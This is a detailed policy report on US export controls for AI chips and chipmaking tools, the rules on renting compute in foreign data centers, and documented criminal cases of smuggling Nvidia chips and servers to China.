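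ASML's most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print very fine patterns in one exposure. The Dutch government has not let ASML sell them to China. SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes 7 nm chips with older machines by exposing the same layer several times, which takes longer and gives the factory more chances to misalign the pattern.

Poorer equipment lowers the yield, the share of manufactured chips that work. According to Blablová and Rahman, SMIC's reported yield at 7 nm is below 50 percent, compared with about 90 percent for TSMC. At those rates, SMIC must make at least 1.8 times as many chips as TSMC to get the same number of working ones.

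BIS first restricted some chipmaking tools in October 2022, along with some of the help Americans could give to advanced chip production in China. It added more tools a year later, apparently to match recent Dutch and Japanese restrictions, as Mondaq reports. Japan had begun requiring licenses for 23 types of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands had done the same for its more advanced non-EUV lithography machines that September. Without such coordination, a Chinese factory that was refused an American tool could often have bought a Japanese or Dutch one.

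In December 2024, BIS claimed control over many more foreign-made tools through two new foreign direct product rules, set out in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). One covers a limited set of tools bound for any embargoed country or Macau. The other covers nearly all remaining chipmaking tools, but only if they are going to companies that BIS has marked on the Entity List for their part in advanced chip production.

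Foreign goods with American parts normally fall under the EAR only if those parts make up at least 25 percent of the content, or 10 percent for sanctioned destinations, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*. BIS removed the minimum for certain tools, so a single American chip in a machine's electronics can bring the machine under the EAR. BIS also told sellers to presume that every tool contains such a chip. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* concludes that the new rules affect virtually every chipmaking machine in the world.

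The rules affect allied suppliers unequally, however. BIS exempted tools exported from countries with comparable controls, including Japan and the Netherlands, but not those from South Korea or Taiwan. ASML and the large Japanese toolmakers are therefore still subject mainly to their own governments' controls, and the United States depends on those governments to keep the controls in place.

Foreign companies also run factories inside China. Until the end of 2025, TSMC could send American tools to its Nanjing plant without a license. *US limits TSMC chipmaking tool shipments to China* (The Daily Star, 2025) reports that BIS withdrew that permission and ended similar arrangements for other foreign chipmakers. BIS planned to grant licenses to keep existing plants running but not to expand or upgrade them. Taiwan's economic ministry said the Nanjing plant accounted for only about 3 percent of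 TSMC's capacity.

### High-bandwidth memory

BIS used the same December 2024 rule to control HBM as a product in its own right. The test is again a density:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in GB/s ÷ area of the memory package or stack, in square millimeters

Exports of high-bandwidth memory to China and other countries under a US arms embargo need a license if the memory's bandwidth density is above 2 GB/s per square millimeter. Two of the three main manufacturers are South Korean, so BIS relies on the foreign direct product rule to control most of the supply.

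Controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) give the United States a second chance to stop an AI chip when it has failed to control the processor. A Chinese company that obtains logic dies, the bare pieces of silicon that do the calculating, still needs HBM to turn them into competitive AI chips. It must make the memory itself, use old stocks or smuggle it.

Huawei's Ascend 910C has a memory bandwidth of about 3,200 GB/s, compared with 8,000 GB/s for Nvidia's B200. Blablová and Rahman found that bandwidth had grown by about 24 percent a year on Chinese chips since 2017 and 13 percent on others, and suggested that Chinese chips could reach parity as early as the next generation if the improvement continued. At those rates, however, closing the 2.5-fold gap would take about ten years, even if the memory controls had no effect.

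### The TSMC dies linked to Huawei

After US restrictions ended Huawei's partnership with TSMC, another Chinese company, Sophgo, ordered chips from TSMC. Reverse engineers later found that the dies made for Sophgo matched those in Huawei's Ascend 910B. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, reported the matter to the authorities and said it had followed all regulations. In July 2025, TSMC was still under investigation and faced a possible fine of more than $1 billion.

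Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC shipped over 2 million Ascend 910B dies to Huawei shell companies after the controls took effect. They don't explain how the estimate was made, and TSMC has not confirmed it, so the number is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

Even so, it implies a very large leak. A 910B has a TPP of about 6,000, or 0.38 H100e. Two million dies could therefore have supplied up to 760,000 H100e, if Huawei had packaged all of them successfully and found enough memory. By comparison, Huawei reportedly produced 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024. Some of those may have contained TSMC dies, in which case the production figure overstates what Chinese factories could make.

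### The January 2025 due-diligence rule

Before 2025, a foundry relied heavily on what its customer told it about a chip. BIS had given foundries one warning sign, the combination of HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but it found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the control threshold (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have a separate packaging company build it into a product above that threshold.

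A foundry could not easily determine a chip's performance from its design. Its contract might forbid it to analyze the customer's confidential files, and the files don't readily reveal performance even when it can analyze them. BIS therefore chose two measures that are easier to verify: the process node, which the foundry knows, and the number of transistors, which it can establish with the packager.

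The rule that took effect in January 2025 reversed the burden of proof. Foundries and packagers must presume that a logic chip made at the 16/14 nm node or below is a controlled data center chip. JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* lists three ways to overcome the presumption:

- An approved or authorized designer attests that the chip is below the performance threshold.
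- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the embargoed countries, and verifies its transistor count.
- An approved packaging company verifies the transistor count.

The limit for a chip without HBM was 30 billion transistors. The H100 has 80 billion.

BIS initially approved 33 designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, MediaTek and Sony, and 24 packaging companies. To join either list, a company must give BIS information about its ownership and record-keeping, and US agencies then assess its compliance history and the risk of diversion. A company cannot qualify if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in an embargoed country or Macau.

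Authorized status is a temporary alternative for designers headquartered in Taiwan or in a country on either of two BIS lists of trusted partners, Country Groups A:1 and A:5. The designer must also have no parent company in an embargoed country or Macau, and must agree to give the foundry information to report to BIS every quarter. These reports identify the designer, the products and the quantities sold, and could also help inspectors build an inventory under a future treaty. The foundry must also complete a questionnaire about signs of a front company, such as a freight forwarder named as the final destination or a customer that seems to be overpaying.

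Authorized designers had until 13 April 2026 to apply for full approval. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) extended the deadline to 31 December 2026. After that, only designers that have applied can count as authorized, and only for 180 days. BIS expected the extension to produce about 20 more approved designers.

### What changed in November 2026

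The two routes based on transistor counts still allowed an unapproved designer to order advanced chips. In November, BIS closed both to any designer located in one of the five newly controlled countries or in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, and to any designer whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there, according to the National Law Review. D:1 and D:4 list countries that BIS considers risky for reasons other than an arms embargo. A foundry must therefore check both where the designer is located and where its ultimate parent has its headquarters.

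| Designer | Ways to overcome the presumption from January 2025 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | Designer's attestation | Unchanged |
| Authorized | Designer's attestation, with quarterly reports by the foundry | Unchanged |
| Neither, with a location or parent in a listed country | Transistor count verified by the foundry or an approved packager | None |
| Neither, based elsewhere | Transistor count verified by the foundry or an approved packager | Unchanged |

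BIS also now requires a license for all destinations when a foundry or packager supplies a controlled data center chip for a designer that is neither approved nor authorized. The January 2025 foundry rule applied worldwide through a paragraph from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS stopped enforcing that May. The new worldwide requirement does not depend on that paragraph.

The rule mainly targets Chinese designers, but it also affects companies in countries friendly to the United States. Holland & Knight points to Israel, whose designers cannot become authorized and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports concern about Samsung's foundry and South Korea's packaging firms, which had used the approved-packager route to process orders from third countries quickly. BIS cut back that route to stop Chinese companies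 from ordering through shell companies in those countries.

TSMC reacted within days. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports, citing sources, that TSMC would halt affected Chinese orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer obtained a US license. Until then, some Chinese designers could use its 7 nm process. Most will now be limited to 28 and 40 nm, without HBM or advanced packaging. Samsung reportedly paused orders as well.

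The hold apparently went beyond Chinese customers and AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* relays a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC had also stopped shipments to some non-Chinese designers while it checked their compliance. A source told Nikkei that the hold affected processors for phones and self-driving cars. TSMC said only that it would follow the rules where they apply, and The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) notes that TSMC had not confirmed the pause.

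The rule is this broad because it relies on a test that foundries can verify. The 16 and 14 nm nodes are about ten years old, and manufacturers use them to make chips for televisions and cars as well as computers. A small designer in Malaysia may therefore have to seek approval or a license for a chip that would be impractical for training a large model.

### Does pressure slow or spur Chinese production?

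Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that China was "right behind us" in AI computing. He also said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to 50 percent, from about 90 percent before the controls. Nvidia had a commercial interest in warning that restrictions help its competitors, but when Chinese companies cannot buy American chips, Huawei does gain customers, and SMIC gains orders from Huawei.

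BIS has said that China responded to the equipment controls by doing more research, building more factories and funding domestic toolmakers. It also notes that Chinese leaders had sought an independent chip industry for decades before the controls. Beijing's reluctance to allow imports of licensed H200s in 2026 suggests that it will protect Chinese chipmakers even when American chips are available.

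More investment does not immediately produce more chips. Blablová and Rahman report that Huawei aimed to make 400,000 Ascend 910B and 910C chips in 2025, twice its 2024 output and equivalent to roughly 150,000 to 300,000 H100e, depending on the mix. Industry sources thought SMIC's yields were worse than published estimates, which would make that target harder to reach. By comparison, BIS approved at least 880,000 H100e of American chips for China in the six months to May 2026, although few had arrived by then.

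Blablová and Rahman conclude that manufacturing limits will keep China at least one generation behind for the next few years, unless export controls weaken or China solves several technical problems unusually fast. They also blame Huawei's software, which developers find unstable and poorly documented. More than 90 percent of the 130 language models in their data from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware, partly because the data include years when Chinese developers could freely buy Nvidia's best chips.

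The two sides of this dispute are partly talking about different controls. Restrictions on finished chips increase demand for Chinese substitutes, while restrictions on tools, memory and foundries limit how many China can supply. The evidence to mid-2025 suggests that the limits on supply had the stronger effect. Huawei's output was growing, but from a low base and with poor yields. That would change if Chinese firms learned to make competitive lithography machines and HBM in volume, because foreign governments could no longer limit production by withholding them.

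## Controlling rented computing power in foreign data centers

Controls on chips, memory and chipmaking tools restrict physical goods, but a company that rents computing power receives none. Its engineers connect to a data center abroad, upload their data and code, and download the trained model.

### Why renting was lawful

Before November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could apparently rent one in Malaysia without anyone breaking the rules. A Malaysian operator with no Chinese parent could buy the chip without a license because Malaysia was not on the 2023 list. It could then sell the Chinese company time on the chip, which BIS did not regard as an export.

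The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) do not cover renting out computing power, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The EAR control the movement of commodities, software and technology. WilmerHale quotes BIS as saying that a cloud provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The customer gets only the results of a calculation. BIS treated hosted software in a similar way, so a foreigner could use a program on an American server as long as they could not download it or obtain its code.

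BIS wrote the opinion 13 years before it controlled AI chips, and did not qualify how it applied to those chips until May 2025. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a policy statement on cloud providers that train models for companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. BIS told suppliers to treat such work as a warning sign of possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. It also said it might add foreign companies to the Entity List for training models that could support such uses. Ordinary commercial rental was still allowed.

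National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that smuggling chips became less attractive because an operator in Southeast Asia could sell computing power to Chinese customers and, as far as it could tell, stay within the law.

### How much compute Chinese companies rent

BIS did not quantify the rentals when it announced its new rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026), and the public evidence is indirect. In ChinaTalk's interview *EMERGENCY EDITION* (January 2025), Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's clouds. He also said Malaysia had added about 3 gigawatts of data center capacity in a few years, roughly Meta's worldwide total at the start of 2024. He attributed much of the increase to ByteDance and other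 Chinese companies but gave no breakdown.

Power capacity gives a rough upper limit on the number of chips. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, so 3 gigawatts could run about 2.1 million of them. The true figure was probably far lower, since data centers also do ordinary computing and take time to fill. If AI chips for Chinese customers used 10 to 50 percent of the power, those customers had the equivalent of 210,000 to 1.1 million H100s in Malaysia. Those percentages are assumptions, and there is little basis for narrowing them without records of who rents what.

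Sales data are even less direct evidence of who uses the chips. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* cites a JPMorgan finding that the share of Nvidia's revenue billed to Singapore addresses rose from 8 to 22 percent in the years after the controls began. Nvidia stopped publishing the figure in July 2025. A billing address doesn't show where a chip was installed or who used it. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. These disclosures should improve estimates of total capacity but not of the share used by Chinese customers.

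Customers can also move their rentals quickly. In July 2026 the Trump administration accused the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI of using Nvidia chips in East Asian data centers. By November, CNBC was reporting that Moonshot had tried to get access in Europe, according to UA.News' *Nvidia restricts chip sales over China leasing*.

### The data center control

BIS responded with section 744.24 of the EAR, which applies to foreign data centers in every country. A supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center if the supplier knows that companies headquartered in Macau or an embargoed country have, or will have, access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP at that data center. A subsidiary counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. BIS reviews applications case by case, so, as Katten notes, the rule does not ban renting computing power to these companies.

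Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' individual TPPs. Each H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them just exceed the threshold, and a Chinese company can use 757 before anyone needs a license under this section. By the National Law Review's calculations, the limit for the B200 is 333 chips, or four full Nvidia GB200 NVL72 racks, which hold 72 B200s each. As WilmerHale reads the rule, BIS counts only the restricted companies' access, so an operator with 10,000 H100s that rents 300 to a Chinese company stays well below the threshold.

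A cluster of 758 H100s is small for a data center. It needs only about 1 megawatt, whereas in May 2025 BIS advised exporters to look closely at sites above 10 megawatts. But TPP measures speed, so the threshold limits how many chips a customer can use at once, not how long it can use them. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, with about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. The same run would take about five months on 757 H100s.

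**Linked sites.** The threshold also applies across linked data centers, which BIS defines as sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". Suppose an operator has a site in Johor, Malaysia, and another in Batam, Indonesia, and rents a Chinese company 500 H100s at the first and 400 at the second:

- Johor: 500 × 15,832 ≈ 7.9 million TPP
- Batam: 400 × 15,832 ≈ 6.3 million TPP
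- Together: about 14.2 million TPP

Neither site exceeds 12 million alone, but together they do, so the arrangement needs a license if the sites count as linked, but not if the operator runs them as separate pools. The definition could cover much of a large cloud company's network, because these companies routinely balance work between sites, even those too far apart to train one model together efficiently. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the compute they provide to restricted customers from the rest.

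The answer is less clear if two unrelated Chinese companies rent the chips, one at each site. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds that the rule doesn't settle whether to add their use together, because BIS's explanation refers to access for "an entity" in one part and for "companies" in another. A cautious operator would count their use together.

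**Indirect access.** BIS also counts compute that a data center provides to an unrestricted customer if that customer trains or helps train models for a restricted company, or provides models to it. For example, if a chip supplier knows that a Singaporean startup will rent 1,000 of its H100s to build a model for a Chinese carmaker, it needs a license to supply them. The last category, providing models, is very broad. It might include a startup that sells a Chinese company access to a finished chatbot, and it is unclear how much of the startup's compute would then count.

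**The presumption of knowledge.** Under the EAR, knowing of a prohibited use includes being aware that one is highly probable, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. BIS expects a supplier to obtain information about how the data center checks its customers, including whether people or companies in restricted countries own or control any of them. If the data center will not or cannot answer, BIS presumes the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. A data center may be unable to answer for innocent reasons. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that its existing contracts may not entitle it to the necessary information about its customers' customers.

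Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) describes a chip that stays in the data center where its owner lawfully installed it. If a restricted customer later gains access above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer (in-country), and whoever has the chip needs a license, even if they had no part in importing it. National Law Review reports that suppliers that ship without a license must warn recipients about this.

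The license requirement for renting out computing power also applies to American operators. A US cloud company can add chips in Malaysia without a license under the separate five-country rule, but it needs one to rent computing power above the threshold to a Chinese company.

**The 90-day deadline.** Data centers that already provided "significant" compute to restricted companies when the rule came out must obtain a license, not just apply for one, by 17 February 2027 to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", which should matter most to operators that want to buy more American chips. BIS does not define "significant" for this purpose, though WilmerHale thinks it means the 12 million threshold. Legal 500 adds that the rule leaves open what happens to an operator that applies in time but gets no answer, which could easily happen given how slowly BIS has been processing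 licenses.

**Recommender systems.** No license is needed if the restricted company uses the compute only for a commercial recommender system and the required report goes to BIS. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. The exemption excludes tools that generate new content, so a system that ranks videos for TikTok users could qualify, but one that also writes product descriptions could not. However, the same chips can also train a language model, and an operator that sees only how many chips its customer is using could not tell whether the customer had switched some of them to that use.

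Section 744.24 does not cover chips in American data centers, because nobody has exported them. In June 2026, two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The bill would not require a license for renting the chips.

### The older rule and its 50 percent test

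BIS also claims that the 2023 ownership test in section 744.23 already covered some rentals. The test applies to chips supplied "for an entity" headquartered in an embargoed country or Macau. According to Holland & Knight, BIS said in November 2026 that this had always included chips for a data center where such a company is the exclusive or primary remote user, meaning it uses more than 50 percent of total compute.

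The test in section 744.24 depends on how much compute a restricted company can use, while the test in section 744.23 depends on that company's share of the data center. The table applies both tests to a single site with H100s and one Chinese customer, assuming that the supplier knows the facts and the recommender exemption does not apply.

| H100s at the site | H100s the customer uses | Share | Aggregate TPP | License under 744.24? | License under 744.23? |
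|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 300 | 75% | 4.7 million | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | 500 | 25% | 7.9 million | No | No |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | 75% | 23.7 million | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% | 31.7 million | Yes | No |

Nvidia seems to have adopted a similar limit. According to UA.News, CNBC reported that the company would not sell to customers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, and the Financial Times reported that it had verbally told data center clients to direct at least 51 percent of their services elsewhere in future contracts. A customer that meets this condition can still need a license under section 744.24, as the last row shows.

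If BIS is right about section 744.23, some suppliers have been violating it since 2023. The National Law Review calls BIS's reading retroactive, and Morrison Foerster describes its claims about past deployments as "contestable". Those claims fit poorly with the 90-day deadline, because BIS is offering existing services a route to a license while describing the supply of chips to some of them as unlawful from the start. A company that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions could reasonably complain that the 2023 text did not mention remote use.

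### The dispute over legal authority

Whether BIS can regulate rentals depends on what the 2018 statute lets it control. BIS calls section 744.24 a "logical extension" of the existing controls. The section regulates the chip, and the EAR already make some exports depend on how the recipient will use the goods. This argument is strongest when a supplier is about to ship chips to a data center it knows will serve Chinese companies.

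BIS's legal case for control is weaker when the chips are already in place. The operator keeps the hardware and sends the customer nothing that the EAR traditionally control, so BIS is coming close to licensing the service itself. WilmerHale sees an apparent expansion of BIS's authority and points out that BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. That counts against BIS but doesn't settle the question, since an agency may ask Congress to confirm a power it already has. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 shields BIS's rules from most ordinary court challenges, so a judge may not consider the question until BIS penalizes someone.

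The Remote Access Security Act would strengthen the legal basis for controlling rented computing power. It would let the Commerce Department require a license for remote access to controlled equipment if the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). BIS could then regulate the rental directly, without having to treat it as a transfer of the chip. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

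Congress may act through another bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, which now contains provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centers. In December, congressional leaders agreed to include the act in the final defense package, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but the package still had to pass.

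### Auditing rented capacity

BIS relies mainly on information that data centers give their suppliers, and an operator could omit a customer. An audit of provisioned capacity, the hardware an operator has set aside for each customer, would check that information against the operator's own systems.

The auditor would first count the chips and compare their serial numbers with purchase records. The scheduler, the software that assigns chips to customers, should show how many chips each account could use at any time. The auditor would then trace each account to its ultimate parent company, add up the TPP available to restricted companies across linked sites, and compare the total with 12 million and those companies' share of the data center with 50 percent.

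The auditor should look for the highest total a company rents at any one time, because an average would be misleading. A company that rents 1,500 H100s for ten days of a 30-day month averages 500, which is below the threshold, although it has access to nearly 24 million TPP during those ten days.

Comparing records can also reveal hidden customers. A site with 2,000 H100s has 1.44 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If customers' bills account for 1.1 million and logs of idle time and repairs for another 100,000, then 240,000 are unaccounted for, the equivalent of 333 chips running constantly. If a declared Chinese customer with 450 H100s turns out to have used those hours too, its total is 783 chips, which exceeds the threshold.

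Such an audit would still miss a Chinese company that rents through a Singaporean intermediary, because the scheduler would list only the intermediary. To identify the company, the auditor would also need contracts and payment records. The scheduler also wouldn't show whether a customer was ranking videos or training a language model. An operator could falsify its logs, which makes evidence from outside its control, such as electricity bills, more useful.

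Eastland writes that Nvidia announced in December that it would require foreign customers that specialize in renting out AI chips to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report the chips' location for US government audits. Location reports could confirm that a chip is still in Johor, but they would not reveal who is using it.

Even accurate audits of individual operators would not limit how much computing power a company rents in total. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, staying below the threshold at each one while renting 7,000 in total. It could use the chips to run existing models or train several smaller models, though it could not easily combine them to train one large model. To detect this, BIS would have to collect the results of many audits and match customers across them.

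## How controlled chips are diverted to China

Renting gives a Chinese company computing power but leaves the chips in a building that someone else controls. A buyer that wants the chips in China and cannot get a license has to obtain them through diversion. The best evidence of how diversion works comes from criminal cases in the United States and Taiwan, where investigators documented who bought the chips, who paid for them and where they went. These cases cover only the schemes that investigators caught, so more careful smugglers may work differently.

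### False buyers inside the United States

A sale between two companies in the United States is not an export and needs no license. A smuggler can therefore buy chips through an American company, tell the seller that they will stay in the country, and export them without a license later, when the seller no longer has any contact with them. The scheme exploits the seller's check on its customer, which depends heavily on what the customer chooses to disclose.

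These purchases leave traces in company records and bank accounts. Prosecutors in Florida charged two American citizens and two Chinese nationals with conspiring to export Nvidia chips to China, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that their Tampa company, Janford Realtor, had a real estate company's name but received $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. The group allegedly exported 400 A100s through Malaysia and Thailand before agents stopped a shipment of 50 H200s.

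### Operation Gatekeeper

US officials announced a much larger case, Operation Gatekeeper, on 8 December 2025. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty that October to smuggling and unlawful exports. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s over about eight months. Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, who deny the charges.

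The Wire China reconstructs the purchases from court documents. Hsu agreed to buy more than 7,000 chips from Lenovo for about $160 million, or roughly $23,000 each. Two Chinese companies paid Hao Global through intermediaries in Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia, China and Taiwan. For the first order, in October 2024, Hsu bought 60 circuit boards, each designed to hold up to eight H100s, for $10.8 million. He told Lenovo's compliance staff that the user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier collected the boards in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Singapore and then to Hong Kong.

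The second buyer was Fortune Global, a logistics company in Hong Kong. It wired $1.5 million to Hao Global in January 2025, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on 2,400 chips costing $55.6 million. This time he named an AI company in Thailand as the user. BIS agents intercepted the first shipment in Atlanta in February.

The smugglers then began sending chips to warehouses around New York. In *Criminal Complaint*, O'Neill (2025), a BIS special agent, alleges that Gong hired workers there to cover Nvidia's labels with ones reading "SANDKYAN", a brand that apparently never existed. According to the complaint, a New York shipping company used the same false descriptions, declaring goods as "adapters" that needed no license, and sent them to a freight facility near Toronto's airport. The paperwork named a Colorado company as the exporter, but agents who visited its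 address found a co-working space where nobody had heard of the company, and they could not identify a valid bank account for it.

In May 2025, agents received information about pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse. An undercover agent watched two workers changing the labels, and BIS removed more than $30 million worth of goods the next day.

The intended recipients thought the undercover agent had stolen the chips. According to *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), one of them offered $1 million to get the chips back but wanted to inspect them first. Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, allegedly helped arrange six inspectors and agreed to make sure they didn't mention China. He also allegedly helped prepare a false story about the customer so that BIS would release the goods. The Wire China reports that the $1 million went to an account controlled by the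 government. When the smugglers arrived with three trucks to collect the chips, agents detained the goods again.

The $160 million figure includes attempted exports, so less than that reached China. O'Neill puts Hao Global's purchases at $60 million or more, and Covering Katy's *Fort Bend Man Pleads Guilty to Smuggling AI Chips to China* reports that prosecutors think about $50 million worth reached China.

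Prosecutors have not accused Lenovo of taking part. Lenovo says it made a standard domestic sale to a customer who falsified his identity and paperwork. It probably could not have seen the money arriving from Hong Kong, but it could have asked why a company as small as Hao Global was ordering so many chips. The US attorney said at a news conference that Hao Global had "virtually no assets or resources" (KEDT, 2025).

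### Resale through third countries

If a smuggler buys chips for delivery to a country where they can be exported without a license, the first export can look lawful. The violation happens when a reseller or freight forwarder sends the chips on to China. The original supplier may never learn of this second shipment, and American customs officers do not see it.

FBI agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer in California, on 1 October 2026. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) alleges that he smuggled servers worth over $300 million to China by telling manufacturers that the users were in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, then using freight forwarders to send the servers to China.

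The alleged evidence described in the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) includes a purchase order for 27 servers with H100s, for about $7.6 million. A packing list showed them going from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, an alleged co-conspirator wrote to a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China. Earthmade also received more than $176 million in 2024 from two Malaysia-based shipping companies. It is odd for shipping companies to pay for servers, since they normally charge for moving goods.

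Investigators found a similar clue in the payments to ALX Solutions, another exporter. The Department of Justice alleges that ALX shipped goods to forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia but received no payments from the companies it claimed to be supplying. The money came from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024.

Taiwan has its own case, involving Nvidia's more advanced B300 chips. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged nine people in August, including an Nvidia manager and two people from Super Micro. They say that 74 servers reached China:

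- 50 went through Indonesia.
- 16 went directly.
- Eight went through Japan and then Hong Kong, with the help of a company that some of the defendants had set up in Japan.

Another 56 servers never left Taiwan. Company staff were supposed to visit any customer buying more than eight such servers, but prosecutors allege that the Nvidia manager authorized the release of the chips. They also allege that some defendants created fake websites and false information to make the sales look genuine. If the prosecutors are right, the failure began inside the supply chain, before a foreign reseller had the goods. Nvidia said it would work with the authorities. Super Micro said its cooperation had led to the arrest of its two former employees.

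### Data centers as cover, and the Super Micro case

A trading company that orders thousands of AI chips may arouse suspicion, but a data center operator has an obvious reason to buy them. A smuggler can therefore buy chips for a real or supposed data center and send some or all of them elsewhere. US officials investigated Megaspeed over suspicions of this kind. The scheme relies on weak checks on the end user. To expose it, an investigator has to compare the purchases with the computers installed and running.

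In March 2026, US prosecutors announced charges against three men tied to the server builder Super Micro:

- Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder who was then on the company's board
- Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office
- Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker

According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, three men arranged for a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and sent them to its facilities in Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly gave Super Micro false documents naming Company-1 as the end user.

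Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors have not said that all of those servers went to China, although news reports often give $2.5 billion as the size of the scheme. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, so the total diverted could be well above that.

After delivery, the defendants allegedly had thousands of non-working "dummy" servers placed where Company-1 was supposedly storing the real ones, to satisfy Super Micro's compliance staff. Some were in a warehouse for a Super Micro audit in August 2025, and the defendants allegedly reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing the replicas, including by changing labels and serial number stickers. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty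 in scheme to divert AI servers* dates the staging to December 2025 and reports that Sun also allegedly made false statements to a Commerce officer.

An inspector who only counts boxes and reads serial numbers can miss such a substitution. Replicas would have failed a test that required them to run a calculation, but inspectors can hardly demand one if the buyer claims the servers are still in storage.

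Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiring to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. A judge will sentence him in September 2027, according to Constantin (2026) in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw's trial was set for 2 November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. The article also relayed reports linking the scheme to a Thai company and to Alibaba, which denies receiving the hardware.

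Super Micro is not a defendant. In a statement quoted in The Stack's *The SVP, the hairdryer and the $2.5 billion*, the company said the alleged conduct violated its policies and compliance controls. It later said its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

The table separates guilty pleas from charges that the latest reports describe as unresolved.

| Case | Guilty pleas | Unresolved charges |
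|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper | Hsu and Hao Global, October 2025 | Gong and Yuan, who pleaded not guilty |
| Super Micro servers | Sun, October 2026 | Liaw, who pleaded not guilty, and Chang, who has not appeared in court |
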